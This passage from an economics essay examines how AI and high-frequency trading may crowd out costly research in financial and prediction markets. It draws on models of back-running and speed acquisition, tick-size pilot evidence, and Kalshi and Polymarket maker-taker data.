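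The effect can even lead to research that wouldn't otherwise happen. If one unit is the most anyone would pay to research one part when nobody is researching the other, demand research that costs two units would never happen on its own. Under Goldstein and Yang's condition, it becomes worthwhile once technology research costs less than about 0.42 units, because the price then reflects so much about technology that somebody who understands demand can bet on demand with little other risk.

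Goldstein and Yang suggest that the reverse happened around the financial crisis. Traders who understood the ordinary business of banks pulled out because they couldn't judge the banks' exposure to exotic assets. If an AI had priced those exposures well, some of these traders might have stayed.

This is reassuring to the extent that risk is what holds people back. Risk plausibly does hold back a fund manager with a large position. Someone who bets $40 on a bridge isn't much worried about risk, so mostly the price effect remains, and that effect was enough to keep the secretary in the first section out of the market.

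People's reason to find things out also depends on the type of question. In the two-coin contract from the first section, if an AI announced how one coin had landed, knowing how the other had landed would become very valuable.

Goldstein and Yang also found that, for a given number of informed traders, prices are most informative when the traders are split evenly between the two kinds of information. A thousand more AIs reading the same filings would therefore improve prices less than a thousand more traders split between filings and local facts.

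### When the AI watches the researcher

An AI that can't get a person's information directly may still profit from it by anticipating the person's orders, as in the example of the foreman's ten small lots in the first section. A person who expects this may not do the research at all.

Take an LMSR with b = 1,000 dollars and a question priced at 50%. A local reporter can spend a day on the phone, which costs her $50 of her time. She will learn that the true probability is either 70% or 30%, with equal chances. The two cases mirror each other, so suppose it is 70%. If she alone moves the price from 50 to 70 cents, her expected profit is

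0.7 × 1,000 × ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.3 × 1,000 × ln(0.30/0.50) = $82.

After paying for her time she is $32 ahead, so she makes the calls.

Now an AI joins the market. It knows nothing about the question but recognises her way of trading. By the time she has moved the price to 55 cents, the AI has inferred what she knows, and it buys until the price reaches 70 cents. She earns $35 in expectation and the AI earns $47. Since $35 doesn't cover the $50 the calls cost her, she never makes them. The AI then has nothing to infer and earns nothing, and the price stays at 50 cents.

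| Price at which the AI infers her news | Her expected profit | The AI's expected profit | Her profit after $50 of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 cents | $15 | $67 | −$35 |
| 55 cents | $35 | $47 | −$15 |
| 58 cents | $52 | $31 | $2 |
| 65 cents | $77 | $6 | $27 |
| Never | $82 | $0 | $32 |

Research would cost some people more than $50 and others less. If costs were spread evenly between $0 and $100, about 82 in every 100 people would do the research without the AI, and 35 would do it if the AI caught on at 55 cents. The research lost would be the more expensive research.

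An AI that could commit to waiting until the price reaches 58 cents would leave the reporter a small profit and earn $31 instead of nothing. But if several AIs were competing, each would gain by trading a little before the others, and the reporter cannot check a promise to wait.

She can defend herself in this market by moving the price to 70 cents in a single purchase, which takes $511 and leaves the AI nothing to gain. Moving it to 55 cents takes $105. The AI's opportunity therefore depends on her having too little money or on a limit on trade size. On an order book, one large purchase works less well because there may not be enough offers at good prices, and she has to buy the rest later.

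### How a researcher can hide

In *Back-Running*, Yang and Zhu (2020) studied what happens when the researcher knows that somebody is watching. They added "back-runners" to a version of Kyle's model with two rounds of trading. A back-runner starts with no information about the asset, but after the first round it gets a noisy signal of how much the researcher bought or sold. In the second round, it trades alongside the researcher.

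Such signals can come from careless order-splitting. In an earlier version, Yang and Zhu (2016) describe an institution that splits an order for 50,000 shares into 500 lots of 100 and sends one every second, which makes the pattern obvious. They also quote the finance scholar Larry Harris as saying that success in anticipating orders depends less on fast connections than on good pattern recognition. This suggests better AI could spread the practice well beyond high-frequency trading.

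If a back-runner can see the researcher's first order accurately, the researcher does best by adding random purchases or sales to it, and so may even sell at first despite having good news. With one back-runner, adding random trades is worthwhile only if the back-runner's signal is very accurate. With ten, it is worthwhile even when each back-runner's error is about as large as the uninformed trading in the whole market.

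The formulas give the size of the damage. I take two equally busy rounds, one researcher, and back-runners that see the first order perfectly:

| | No back-runner | One | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's expected profit (no back-runner = 100) | 100 | 74 | 78 |
| Back-runners' combined profit | 0 | 21 | 6 |
| Uninformed traders' loss | 100 | 95 | 84 |

One back-runner reduces the researcher's profit by about a quarter. Ten reduce it slightly less, because they compete with each other and the researcher adds more noise. Yang and Zhu found that with enough back-runners, more accurate signals can even raise the researcher's profit and lower the back-runners' profit. Uninformed traders gain from back-running because the researcher trades more cautiously.

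With one back-runner, the price reflects 23% of the researcher's information after the first round, compared with 31% without the back-runner. After the second round it reflects 73%, compared with 65%. So if the researcher would have done the work anyway, back-running delays the information but gets more of it into the final price.

The 2016 version also lets the researcher choose how much to spend on research, and spending more raises the chance of learning the asset's value. Cheaper information about orders reduces this spending, but only slightly in Yang and Zhu's numerical example. With the cost function they chose, a perfect back-runner lowers the chance of success from about 74% to 72%, and the final price is still more accurate on average. The effect is much milder than in the reporter's case because the last few percentage points of success are very expensive in their example, so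 a smaller reward makes the researcher give up only those. The reporter either makes her phone calls or doesn't, so a modest cut in her profit can lead her to stop making them.

Access to data can matter as much as skill at reading it. In Yang and Zhu's model, everyone sees the total order flow, so a firm that knows what uninformed traders ordered can subtract it to work out what the researcher ordered. They apply this to firms that pay US retail brokers to handle their customers' orders. Treating small investors as the uninformed traders, they estimate that back-running on this knowledge could be worth billions of dollars a year. That figure comes from a simplified model, not from any firm's actual earnings.

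### Narrow spreads can be a bad sign

The previous section treated a wide spread as a warning that better-informed traders were driving others away. But research can also disappear while spreads narrow. Baldauf and Mollner (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance*, modelled a stock that trades on several exchanges. In their model, some investors pay for research, others trade for reasons such as hedging, and high-frequency traders either post offers or wait for a chance to take them.

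An investor with good news sends purchase orders to all the exchanges at once, but random delays make them arrive at slightly different times. When the first order goes through, the market maker takes it as a sign of news and tries to cancel its offers elsewhere. After two have gone through, other fast traders, whom Baldauf and Mollner call snipers, rush to buy the shares still on offer. The faster the market maker and snipers are, the fewer shares the investor gets at the old price.

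Research then earns less, so investors do less of it, and prices contain less information about the company. But the spread narrows, partly because market makers avoid more of the bad trades and partly because fewer investors have private information to use against them. Someone who judged the market by trading costs alone would think it had improved.

Sniping is a more harmful reaction to news than cancelling an offer. A market maker that cancels avoids a loss, but if a sniper takes the offer first, the market maker loses money to somebody who produced no information and has to set a wider spread to cover the loss. In Baldauf and Mollner's analysis, sniping therefore gives the market a worse combination of spreads and research than it could have had. The same distinction would apply to AIs. An AI market maker that withdraws its offers when it detects a researcher takes away part of the reward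 for research but lowers costs for everybody else, while an AI that buys ahead of the researcher takes the reward for itself.

### Quick information and careful information

AI lowers the cost of both speed and knowledge. In *Speed Acquisition* (Huang and Yueshen, 2018), investors pay separately for knowledge, meaning a more accurate signal, and for speed, which lets them trade in the first of two rounds instead of the second. Speed here includes anything that shortens the time from data to finished trade, such as more analysts or a quicker compliance check.

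Not everybody buys speed, because trading early is worthless if everyone does it. When speed gets cheaper, more investors trade in the first round, which makes the early price more informative. But fewer are left for the second round, and the final price can end up less informative than before, because each round has its own noise. In models of this kind, the evidence from a round of trading grows with the square of how heavily informed investors bet in it, so splitting the same investors into two equal groups halves the total evidence.

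Even a fall in the cost of information can make the final price worse. Everyone buys more information, and the fast investors push more of it into the early price, which leaves less profit for the slow ones. If this hurts the slow investors more than the fast ones, some of them pay to become fast, and the split between rounds can do more harm than the extra information does good. If it hurts the fast investors more, some of them slow down and the problem doesn't arise. The model allows both outcomes, so it shows that cheaper information can harm prices but not how often it does.

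*Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2018) gives a similar warning for a different reason. Rough information is available before careful analysis, because filtering out errors takes time. When rough information gets cheaper, more people trade on it immediately. The price has then moved by the time an analyst finishes checking the information, so the analysis earns less and fewer people pay for it. Prices can become more informative soon after news arrives but less informative in the long run. An earlier version of the paper notes an exception: when rough information is very unreliable, traders who act on it make many mistakes, and an analyst can profit from correcting them.

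Dugast and Foucault's later paper, *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (2025), is more optimistic. It models "data miners", who try one possible predictor of an asset's value after another until they find one that is accurate enough. More computing power makes them pickier, because each attempt costs less. More data improves the best predictors available, but it can make data miners settle for worse ones, since competition is stronger and a good predictor takes more attempts to find. Even so, the paper concludes that more data always makes prices more informative. Asset managers can earn less on average as a result.

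The two models give different results because they describe different effects of cheap data. In the 2018 model, it lets people trade before the careful work is done, while in the 2025 model it gives researchers more places to look. AI plausibly does both, since a program can trade on a company's filing within a second of its release or test thousands of unusual data sources. AI also makes careful analysis cheaper, which should offset some of the reward lost to early trading. If early trading still crowds out careful analysis on balance, prices should reflect news more accurately on the day it arrives but predict profits that are years away less accurately.

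## What high-frequency trading did to stock prices and research

Stock markets already have traders that no human can keep up with. In the early 2000s, high-frequency trading (HFT) firms began using computers that react to news and to other people's orders within milliseconds. By 2014 they accounted for about half of trading volume in US shares and a third in Europe, according to estimates cited in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Informativeness* (Gider, Schmickler and Westheide, 2021). Some of the models in the previous section predict that such traders make prices reflect news sooner but discourage the research that uncovers it. Economists have tested both predictions on real share prices.

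### Posting offers and taking them

Some HFT firms mainly post offers, as traditional market makers did, and can quote narrower spreads because they cancel outdated offers quickly. Others mainly take offers, either by accepting outdated ones before they can be cancelled or by buying ahead of the rest of a large fund's order.

Suppose a maker offers a share at $10.02 when news from another market makes it worth $10.05. If a taker's message arrives before the maker's cancellation, the taker gains 3 cents a share at the maker's expense. The price reaches $10.05 either way. If the maker loses such a race in one trade out of 20, it needs an extra 0.16 cents a share on each of the other 19 to break even. Firms also spend money on faster equipment to win these races, though winning one moves the price only a tiny fraction of a second sooner.

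In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2024) counted the chances for such races in 120 US stocks between 2010 and 2023. They found 68 per stock on an average day and up to 1,211 on the busiest. When the count was one standard deviation higher, offer-taking by HFT firms was 1% higher and offer-posting was 1.6% lower, which is consistent with market makers pulling back when they expect to lose races. They also cite Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), who found that taking offers makes up a large part of HFT activity in most races.

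Neither business requires much understanding of the company whose shares are traded. HFT firms usually close their positions within the day, so whether a drug trial will succeed next year hardly matters to them. Ibikunle and colleagues found that HFT firms start taking more offers only on the day of an unscheduled announcement, such as a merger. A separate measure, designed to detect trading by informed investors, starts to rise about three days earlier. HFT firms therefore seem to react to news once it is public rather than discover it beforehand.

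A price can reflect a fact only if somebody discovers the fact and somebody trades on it. High-frequency trading clearly speeds up the trading, but its effect on discovery is an open question.

### Cheaper trades and quicker prices

Early evidence was favourable. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) linked algorithmic trading to better liquidity. Algorithmic trading is broader than HFT because it also includes the programs ordinary funds use to split up their orders. Lee and Watts (2018) review such studies in *Tick Size Tolls* and attribute the improvement to more efficient quoting.

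Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014) studied trades that Nasdaq had labelled as coming from high-frequency trading (HFT) firms. According to Yan's summary in *The Real Effects of Algorithmic Trading* (2019), the firms tended to trade against temporary pricing errors and in the direction of lasting price changes, which pushed prices closer to what the shares were worth. Brogaard and his co-authors conceded that HFT firms might impose heavy losses on long-term investors by taking offers around economic news, possibly enough to cancel out the benefits. But other HFT firms were posting offers at the same moments, and the net effect looked positive.

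Later studies mostly agree that small trades became cheaper with high-frequency trading (HFT). Gider and colleagues found that the average bid-ask spread fell by about 11% after HFT arrived on an exchange. Someone buying 100 shares gets the full benefit of the narrower spread.

When a fund buys 500,000 shares, the first pieces of its order can give away the rest. Yan quotes a scene from Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys*, in which a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada sees 100,000 shares of the chipmaker AMD on offer at $4, spread over four exchanges. When he presses Enter to buy them all, the offers vanish and the price jumps.

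Two studies cited by Gider and colleagues concluded that HFT firms can apparently identify large institutional orders. Van Kervel and Menkveld (2019) used Swedish data, and Korajczyk and Murphy (2019) used Canadian data. Korajczyk and Murphy also found that HFT makes large informed trades more expensive. One study found that HFT raised institutions' overall trading costs in the US, but another found no significant effect in the UK.

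The cost of large orders matters because large funds do much of the research. The favourable results above show that prices absorb existing information faster, which could remain true while people discover less and less. None of those results measures research.

### Earnings news before the announcement

US companies report their earnings every quarter on dates known in advance. A fund that has worked out that sales are going well can buy shares in the weeks before the report, and its buying moves the price early. If nobody has done that work, the whole price change comes when the report is released.

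*Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller 2018) turned this into a measure of research called the price jump ratio. The ratio is the return around the announcement divided by the return over the month up to and including the announcement. If a share rises by 10% over the month and 6 of those percentage points come around the announcement, the ratio is 0.6. A higher ratio means less of the news was already reflected in the price before the announcement.

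Weller studied 54,879 company-quarters and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading reduced the amount of information in prices before earnings announcements by 9–13%. The effect appeared up to a month ahead.

Algorithmic traders might simply choose stocks that few people research, so Weller needed something that affects algorithmic trading for reasons unrelated to research. He used the share price. US exchanges quote most shares in steps of one cent, called the tick size. If a company's value changes by 0.02%, a $100 share should move by 2 cents, so algorithms have to update their quotes. A $10 share should move by a fifth of a cent, which is less than one tick, so the quotes can stay the same. Higher-priced shares therefore attract more algorithmic trading. The method works only if, after controlling for things like company size, the share price has no other connection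 to how much research people do. That is plausible, since a company can change its share price by splitting its shares, but nobody can prove it.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. In October 2016, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started a two-year pilot that raised the tick size from 1 cent to 5 cents for about 1,200 randomly chosen small companies, while about 1,400 others stayed at 1 cent. A larger tick makes some fast strategies less profitable, because a program has to improve the price by 5 cents instead of 1 to jump ahead of someone else's offer, and because quotes go out of date less often.

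Lee and Watts compared the two groups:

| Outcome | Effect of the larger tick |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading (average of four indicators) | Fell by about 11% |
| Price jump ratio | Fell by about 4–5%, with weak statistical support |
| Similarity of the share's movements to the market's | Fell by about 4% |
| Human visits to the company's filings in the weeks before earnings | Rose by 1–4% |
| Price reaction to the earnings report | Fell by about 7% |
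| Trading volume around earnings reports | Fell by about 18–27% |

Share prices in the 5-cent group also predicted earnings surprises better over the preceding quarter, and the statistical evidence for this is stronger than for the jump ratio. Prices adjusted no more slowly after the report than before. So they seem to have reacted less on the day because they already reflected more of the news, not because the market had become slower.

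But the experiment randomised the tick size, not the amount of algorithmic trading, and Lee and Watts acknowledge that the larger tick might have encouraged research in some other way. Other studies of the pilot found that trading became cheaper for institutions and more expensive for small investors. Cheaper trading could have led institutions to do more research even if nobody had been anticipating their orders. Algorithmic trading also fell by only 11%, so we can't infer from the pilot what a market without HFT would look like.

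But the larger tick also widened bid-ask spreads in the 5-cent group by about 0.24% of the share price. Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2020), in *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks*, found that among affected companies whose spreads had been small, share prices fell by 1.75–3.2% relative to the control group.

### Why small companies

The SEC admitted only companies worth $3 billion or less to the pilot, so the results come from small companies. Half of those that Lee and Watts studied were worth less than about $450 million. In *The Fast and the Incurious* (Andrews, 2021), Lee said that the tick size might matter less for giant companies with millions of investors.

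Crowding out may also be worse in small companies. A fund's order is a larger share of the day's trading, so it is harder to hide. Fewer analysts follow the company, so if one investor gives up, someone else is less likely to find the same facts. Lee compares the algorithms to "gnats on an elephant" and says that investors returned once the algorithms had gone.

Yan's results fit this explanation. Using data from 2012 onwards, he found that the harm from algorithmic trading was greatest for stocks that are hard to trade and for companies with few analysts. Gider and colleagues instead found larger losses of information in large companies, where HFT firms are more active, but this difference was statistically weak. They found clearer evidence that losses were larger for young companies than for old ones, at least for profits four or five years ahead. Young companies have a short record to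 extrapolate from, so understanding them takes more research.

### Profits several years away

Weller's result may reflect a fairly harmless delay, because the earnings report still corrects the price, only a few weeks late. Losing information about profits years ahead would be more serious, because no scheduled announcement will soon correct the price, and investors use such prices to decide which companies to fund.

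Gider and colleagues looked for this loss in data from 18 stock exchanges from 1993 to 2012. HFT began on 13 of them at different times between 2003 and 2009. The other five, in Seoul, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Singapore and Hong Kong, served as a comparison because taxes, fees or trading rules kept HFT out. For each exchange and year, they measured how well differences in companies' market values predicted differences in their later cash flows and investment. They then compared the change on exchanges where HFT had started with the change elsewhere.

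The table gives the estimated fall in predictive power, as a share of one standard deviation of the measure.

| Years ahead | Predicting cash flows | Predicting investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% (not statistically significant) | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 43% |
| 3 | 56% | 47% |
| 4 | 68% | 51% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% |

The loss grows with the horizon, which is consistent with Dugast and Foucault's 2018 model if quick trading crowds out slower analysis. The narrower spreads also fit Baldauf and Mollner's prediction that faster traders would reduce both spreads and research.

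Fund managers also behaved as if they were doing less research. Their holdings moved closer to a portfolio that owns every company in proportion to its size, and the active changes they made from year to year fell by 68% of one standard deviation. The shift in holdings was less certain than the fall in active changes, and it faded after some years. Gider and colleagues suggest that managers adapted by holding their chosen positions for longer.

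The direction of these large effects is more believable than their size. HFT began on only 13 exchanges, all within seven years, and the researchers had to estimate the start dates from jumps in cancelled orders or drops in trade size. Index funds were growing over the same period, which would also make fund holdings look more passive, and the financial crisis fell in the middle of it. When Gider and colleagues left out the US, where exchange-traded funds grew most, the five-year result for cash flows became slightly stronger. Controlling for trading in such funds reduced it by about a fifth. Differences in exposure to crises didn't seem to explain the results either. But with so few exchanges, some other change that followed the same timetable could still explain them.

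### Whether managers learn from the share price

When managers use their company's share price to guide investment, they come especially close to Hayek's idea of pooling scattered knowledge. Managers know their own factories and accounts better than any investor does, but investors together may know more about customers, competitors and the wider economy. If the share price rises after the company hints at a new product, managers may take this as evidence that the product will sell, and invest more. Economists therefore examine how closely a company's investment follows its share price. If the link weakens, managers may be learning less from the price.

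Whether managers can learn from a stock price is a separate question from whether the price is accurate. If a price instantly reflected everything in the company's own accounts, it would predict profits well, but the company's managers would learn nothing from it because they already have the accounts.

Yan found that companies' investment followed their share prices less closely when algorithmic trading was heavier. He used the same indicators as Weller and the same argument about share prices and tick sizes. Companies with more algorithmic trading later had lower returns on assets and slower sales growth. Financial analysts also seemed to learn less from prices when revising their long-term forecasts. Ye and colleagues studied changes in tick size and found that a larger tick reduced algorithmic trading and made investment follow prices more closely.

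Aliyev, Huseynov and Rzayev (2022), in *Algorithmic Trading and Investment-to-Price Sensitivity*, found the opposite. In US data from 1996 to 2019, an average level of algorithmic trading increased the response of next year's capital spending to a change in the share price by about 50%. Managers' earnings forecasts also responded more accurately to prices, and companies with more algorithmic trading later performed better. To check that algorithms caused the change, Aliyev and colleagues compared companies affected by the New York Stock Exchange's introduction of autoquote, which automated quote updates, with companies on Nasdaq.

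Studies also disagree about direct signs of research. Lee and Watts found slightly more human visits to company filings when algorithmic trading fell, while Aliyev and colleagues found more visits where algorithmic trading was heavier. Lee and Watts used the tick size pilot, which has the advantage of random assignment, but its effect on visits was small.

Timing may explain part of the conflict. Autoquote arrived in 2003, when quoting by hand was still common, and it mainly helped traders who post offers. Yan's data begin almost a decade later, when fast market making was already widespread and further growth in algorithmic trading might have brought more of the harmful kind. Differences in the indicators are less likely to explain it, since both sides rely partly on how many orders or quotes traders send per completed trade.

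Aliyev and colleagues' results, published in 2025 as *The good and evil of algos*, also suggest that the effect depends on the trading strategy. For 120 randomly selected stocks, they counted how often fast traders had a chance to profit from outdated offers. Investment followed prices less closely where such chances were more common, even though algorithmic trading as a whole made investment follow prices more closely.

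### Makers help and takers hurt

Public data don't identify HFT firms, so most of these studies rely on indicators like cancelled orders and very small trades, which don't show whether HFT firms are posting offers or taking them. To tell these apart, Ibikunle and colleagues used Nasdaq records for 120 stocks in 2009 that show whether an HFT firm posted the offer, took it, or did neither. They trained a machine-learning model to predict these records from 24 public measures of trading, then applied it to 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023.

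They then repeated Weller's test with two measures of HFT instead of one. In stocks where HFT firms took many offers (41% of volume) rather than few (22%), the price jump ratio was 6.6% higher than average, so less of the earnings news had reached the price early. In stocks where they posted many offers (26%) rather than few (13%), the ratio was 3.3% lower. A second test, of how well current share returns anticipate next quarter's earnings, gave the same pattern.

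The difference between taking and posting offers can explain how Weller and the early favourable studies could both be right. Weller's indicators rise with offer-taking and fall with offer-posting, so he was probably measuring mostly traders who take offers. Hendershott and his co-authors measured liquidity, which traders who post offers improve.

Ibikunle and colleagues don't claim that HFT caused these differences, and HFT firms may choose to take offers in stocks that already attract little research. They trained their model on 2009 data, and strategies may have changed since. But it detected a fall in both kinds of HFT when one exchange introduced a deliberate delay in 2017, which suggests it still worked eight years later.

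If both kinds of HFT grew by the amounts above, the harm from takers would outweigh the help from makers, and the average jump ratio would rise from about 0.52 to 0.53. This net effect on earnings news is small compared with the separate effects of takers and makers. In a market that attracted mainly makers, the jump ratio could fall instead.

### What changes when the fast trader also understands

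High-frequency trading (HFT) is an imperfect guide to the effects of stronger AI, because HFT firms displaced research that they couldn't do themselves. When a fund stopped studying a small manufacturer because algorithms kept anticipating the fund's orders, those algorithms did not assess the manufacturer's prospects in its place. A strong AI could do that research itself by reading the company's filings, estimating demand for its products and comparing it with every competitor.

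The AI could also keep doing research under conditions that drive people out. The reporter in the previous section gave up her phone calls because they cost $50 and early detection cut her expected trading profit to $35. If an AI could do equivalent research for $5, it would still make $30 after being detected, so order anticipation would reduce its profit without stopping the research.

AI analysis could reverse some of the losses that high-frequency trading seems to have caused. Small companies with few analysts would benefit most, since studying one more company takes an AI little extra work. The delay between quick and careful trading, which causes the harm in Dugast and Foucault's 2018 model, might also shrink. If careful analysis takes minutes instead of weeks, the price has less time to move before careful traders act.

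Prices might still fail to predict profits five years ahead, because even if analysis costs little, someone who correctly concludes that a company is undervalued may have to wait years for the price to catch up. Meanwhile their money is tied up, and they can't be sure they're right. But an AI managing a pension fund's money could hold shares for years, unlike HFT firms, which rarely hold them overnight.

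Other facts are known only to people, such as a fault an engineer finds in a bridge bearing or a supermarket buyer's decision to drop a supplier. The cost of getting these facts hasn't fallen, so losing trading profit can still stop people from seeking them out or acting on them. The HFT evidence applies most directly to these facts, because the AI, like an HFT firm, can profit from watching people trade but can't replace their information if they stop.

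An AI could also be better than HFT firms at detecting and using other traders' information. HFT firms learned to recognise large institutional orders, which leave a trail of hundreds of small trades. They had little to gain from looking for individuals who make a single small purchase and leave almost no trail. An AI that could easily study every account's past trades might learn which small traders tend to be right, and copy their trades.

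None of the studies of HFT separates research that an AI could take over from facts that only people could supply. An analyst's forecast of next quarter's earnings may combine a spreadsheet built from public filings with a remark from a supplier, and the jump ratio measures both together. The studies of company investment come closest to separating them, because managers can already see their own accounts and learn from the price only what outsiders add. But much of what outsiders add, such as estimates of consumer demand, may also come from public data that an AI could analyse. If AI takes over research on those data, share prices could predict earnings better than ever while reflecting less of what suppliers, customers and employees know.

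## Who wins and who pays on Kalshi and Polymarket

Researchers can measure who profits from whom more easily on prediction markets than on stock markets, because every prediction market contract ends up worth either $1 or nothing. Shares never settle at a known true value, so researchers who study high-frequency trading have to estimate who profits from whom. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, also publishes which side of each trade posted the offer and which accepted it. Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, where researchers can follow individual accounts.

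### Makers earn most where insiders trade

In February 2026, Kalshi customers could bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bought NO contracts, which pay $1 if the event doesn't happen. The price of YES fell from about 70 cents to 30. In Glosten and Milgrom's model, makers would have had to quote a wide spread to avoid losing money to such well-informed customers, but makers on this market still earned $29,274.

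Bartlett and O'Hara found this is the usual outcome. They studied 41.6 million trades between July 2021 and March 2026, and compared "single-name" markets, which are about one person or company, with "broad-based" markets on things like inflation, share indices and Bitcoin. The same amount of net buying moved prices further in single-name markets, and the moves lasted, which suggests the buyers knew something. Yet makers earned more than twice as much per contract in single-name markets as in broad-based ones.

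| | Single-name markets | Broad-based markets |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts on which the maker won | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Average gain on a winning contract | 16.34 cents | 24.21 cents |
| Average loss on a losing contract | 23.13 cents | 26.59 cents |
| Average profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |

On 100 single-name contracts, a maker gains about $10.36 on the 63 or so that win and loses about $8.47 on the rest, for a profit of roughly $1.90. Makers lose more on a bad contract than they gain on a good one, so they profit only if they win often.

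The spread is too small to explain this. Makers mostly hold their contracts until the outcome is known, so a maker who sells YES at 50 cents to someone who knows the event will happen loses 50 cents. The average half-spread is about 3 cents, which would cover such losses only if at most 6% of takers knew the outcome.

Makers win often because takers overpay for YES. In single-name markets, takers chose YES for 61% of contracts, but only about a third of contracts settled that way. That mismatch alone would give makers a win rate of 54%. Their actual rate was higher because takers tended to choose YES in markets that settled NO. Contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time, and the typical single-name market traded 4.5 percentage points above the true frequency, compared with 0.2 points in broad-based markets. Questions about celebrities and chief executives attract insiders,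 but they also attract people with strong opinions, whose losses cover what makers lose to the insiders.

Market makers sometimes lose money to traders who understand a market's rules better. In January 2026, one market asked whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on its earnings call. A co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers" and the YES price jumped. But only the exact phrase counted, and traders who had understood the rules bought NO for the next 40 minutes. Makers lost $85,407 during the call. Those traders didn't need inside information. An AI could follow a thousand such calls at once and check each phrase against the rules.

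YES is plainly overpriced, so it is odd that traders haven't competed the overpricing away. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that someone who only sold YES in every settled single-name market would have made $9.91 million, compared with the $4.58 million makers earned from both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the event happened in every one of the worst fifth of markets for that seller. Sellers of YES are most exposed when insiders know the answer is yes. A good AI forecaster could avoid some of those markets, so it might bring YES prices down where human traders haven't.

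Makers can also anticipate some losses in time to react. After very one-sided trading in a single-name market, they lost an average of $12 on the next $500 of trading, while after the most balanced trading they gained $41. A program that withdraws its offers whenever trading becomes one-sided would avoid some of these losses.

### How much overpayment the makers need

Bartlett and O'Hara's totals allow a rough calculation of how far takers could improve before makers earned nothing. In settled single-name markets, makers gained $9.91 million from takers who bought YES and lost $5.32 million to takers who bought NO. So the gain from YES buyers could fall by 46% before makers broke even. Spread over the roughly 146 million contracts on which takers bought YES, that is a fall in the average overpayment from 6.8 cents to 3.6. (The 6.8 cents is larger than the 4.5-point gap above mainly because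 it gives busy markets more weight.)

This calculation holds everything else fixed, including the number of contracts, the side that takers choose and the winnings of NO buyers. Those winnings are unlikely to stay fixed, because they come partly from the same overpricing. If every YES price fell by the same amount, makers would receive less for the YES contracts they sell but also pay less for those they buy. They would then break even only after a fall of 8.8 cents, which is more than the whole overpricing. So makers could still profit after a general price correction if takers kept betting as they do now.

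Makers are more vulnerable to a change in who bets. The table gives the change that would reduce their returns to zero if everything else stayed the same.

| What changes | Makers break even after |
|---|---|
| Average overpayment by takers who buy YES | a 46% fall |
| Takers' losing YES bets | a 25% fall |
| All of takers' losing bets | an 18% fall |
| Takers' winning bets | a 23% rise |

AI could plausibly affect the last two rows at once, by talking some people out of bad bets and placing good ones itself. If losing bets fell 10% and winning bets rose 10%, makers would lose almost all their profit.

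The real margin is thinner because these profits are before fees. Since April 2025, Kalshi has charged makers up to 0.44 cents a contract in some markets. If makers had paid the top rate on every contract, the 46% in the first row would be 36%. Profits are also very uneven, with a mean of $306 per single-name market but a median of only $4.48. Makers in a typical small market therefore have little reason to stay if conditions get worse.

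So far takers have not become better at picking the winning side. Bartlett and O'Hara compared makers' actual win rate with the rate they would have if takers' choice of side were unrelated to the outcome. In single-name markets, the difference was close to zero through 2023 and most of 2024 but reached 10–18 percentage points by early 2026. Makers' profit per contract stayed between 1 and 3 cents throughout, because their losses to takers on the winning side also grew.

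Besides overpaying for YES, traders lose money by buying low-priced contracts. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025 and found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. Contracts that cost more than 50 cents earned a small profit. The average return was about −20%, but this doesn't mean that traders as a group lost 20% of their money. If a 5-cent contract fails, its buyer loses 100%, while the person who paid 95 cents for the other side gains 5%. Those returns average −47%, although before fees one person won the 5 cents that the other lost.

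Makers did better than takers here too. In Bürgi and colleagues' model, people disagree about an event's probability, and those with the most extreme views accept an existing offer because they don't want to risk missing the bet. Modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overestimate small chances were enough for the model to reproduce the pattern on Kalshi. Bürgi and colleagues also found some evidence that the long-shot bias was shrinking, so other mistakes may not be growing the way the preference for YES in single-name markets is.

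### Three per cent of accounts

Most Polymarket traders contribute money but little information, according to Gomez-Cram, a finance scholar at London Business School, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* To separate skill from luck, Gomez-Cram and three co-authors analysed 1.72 million accounts that traded $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains their method.

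For each account, the researchers kept the events it had bet on and the size, price and time of every trade. They then randomly chose which side it bet on in each event and recalculated its profit, repeating this 10,000 times. An account counted as skilled if it had traded in at least ten events and its real profit beat about 95% of the random versions. About 54,000 accounts passed, or 3.14% of the total. Their trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome, and accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the truth.

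Some accounts will pass a 5% threshold by luck. But when the researchers classified accounts on one set of events and tested them on another, 44% of those classified as skilled passed again, compared with about 5% expected by luck.

Sixty-seven percent of accounts lost money. Skilled accounts and market makers took a little over 30% of the gains, and nearly all the rest went to winners the test could not distinguish from lucky ones. Gomez-Cram says that the unskilled majority produces most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate, and that its losses fund the informed minority. So a very large number of people could stop trading without any information being lost, if someone replaced their money.

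The test can't show what information is behind a skilled account's trades. Nechepurenko points out that a trader who is good at pricing basketball bets would look the same as one who trades on classified information. The test also uses only trading records, so a skilled account could belong to a person, a program or a person who uses one. It therefore can't measure how much of the information in prices comes from humans.

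The ten-event minimum excludes people who bet once on a single valuable secret. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. Gomez-Cram and his co-authors screened for such cases separately, using signs such as a new account betting on one event and then going quiet, and flagged 1,950 accounts. Nobody has measured how many of these belonged to insiders. Such secrets are the clearest example of private information that an AI could not work out from public sources, but exchanges and prosecutors are trying to keep many of them out of the market.

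### Counting the bots

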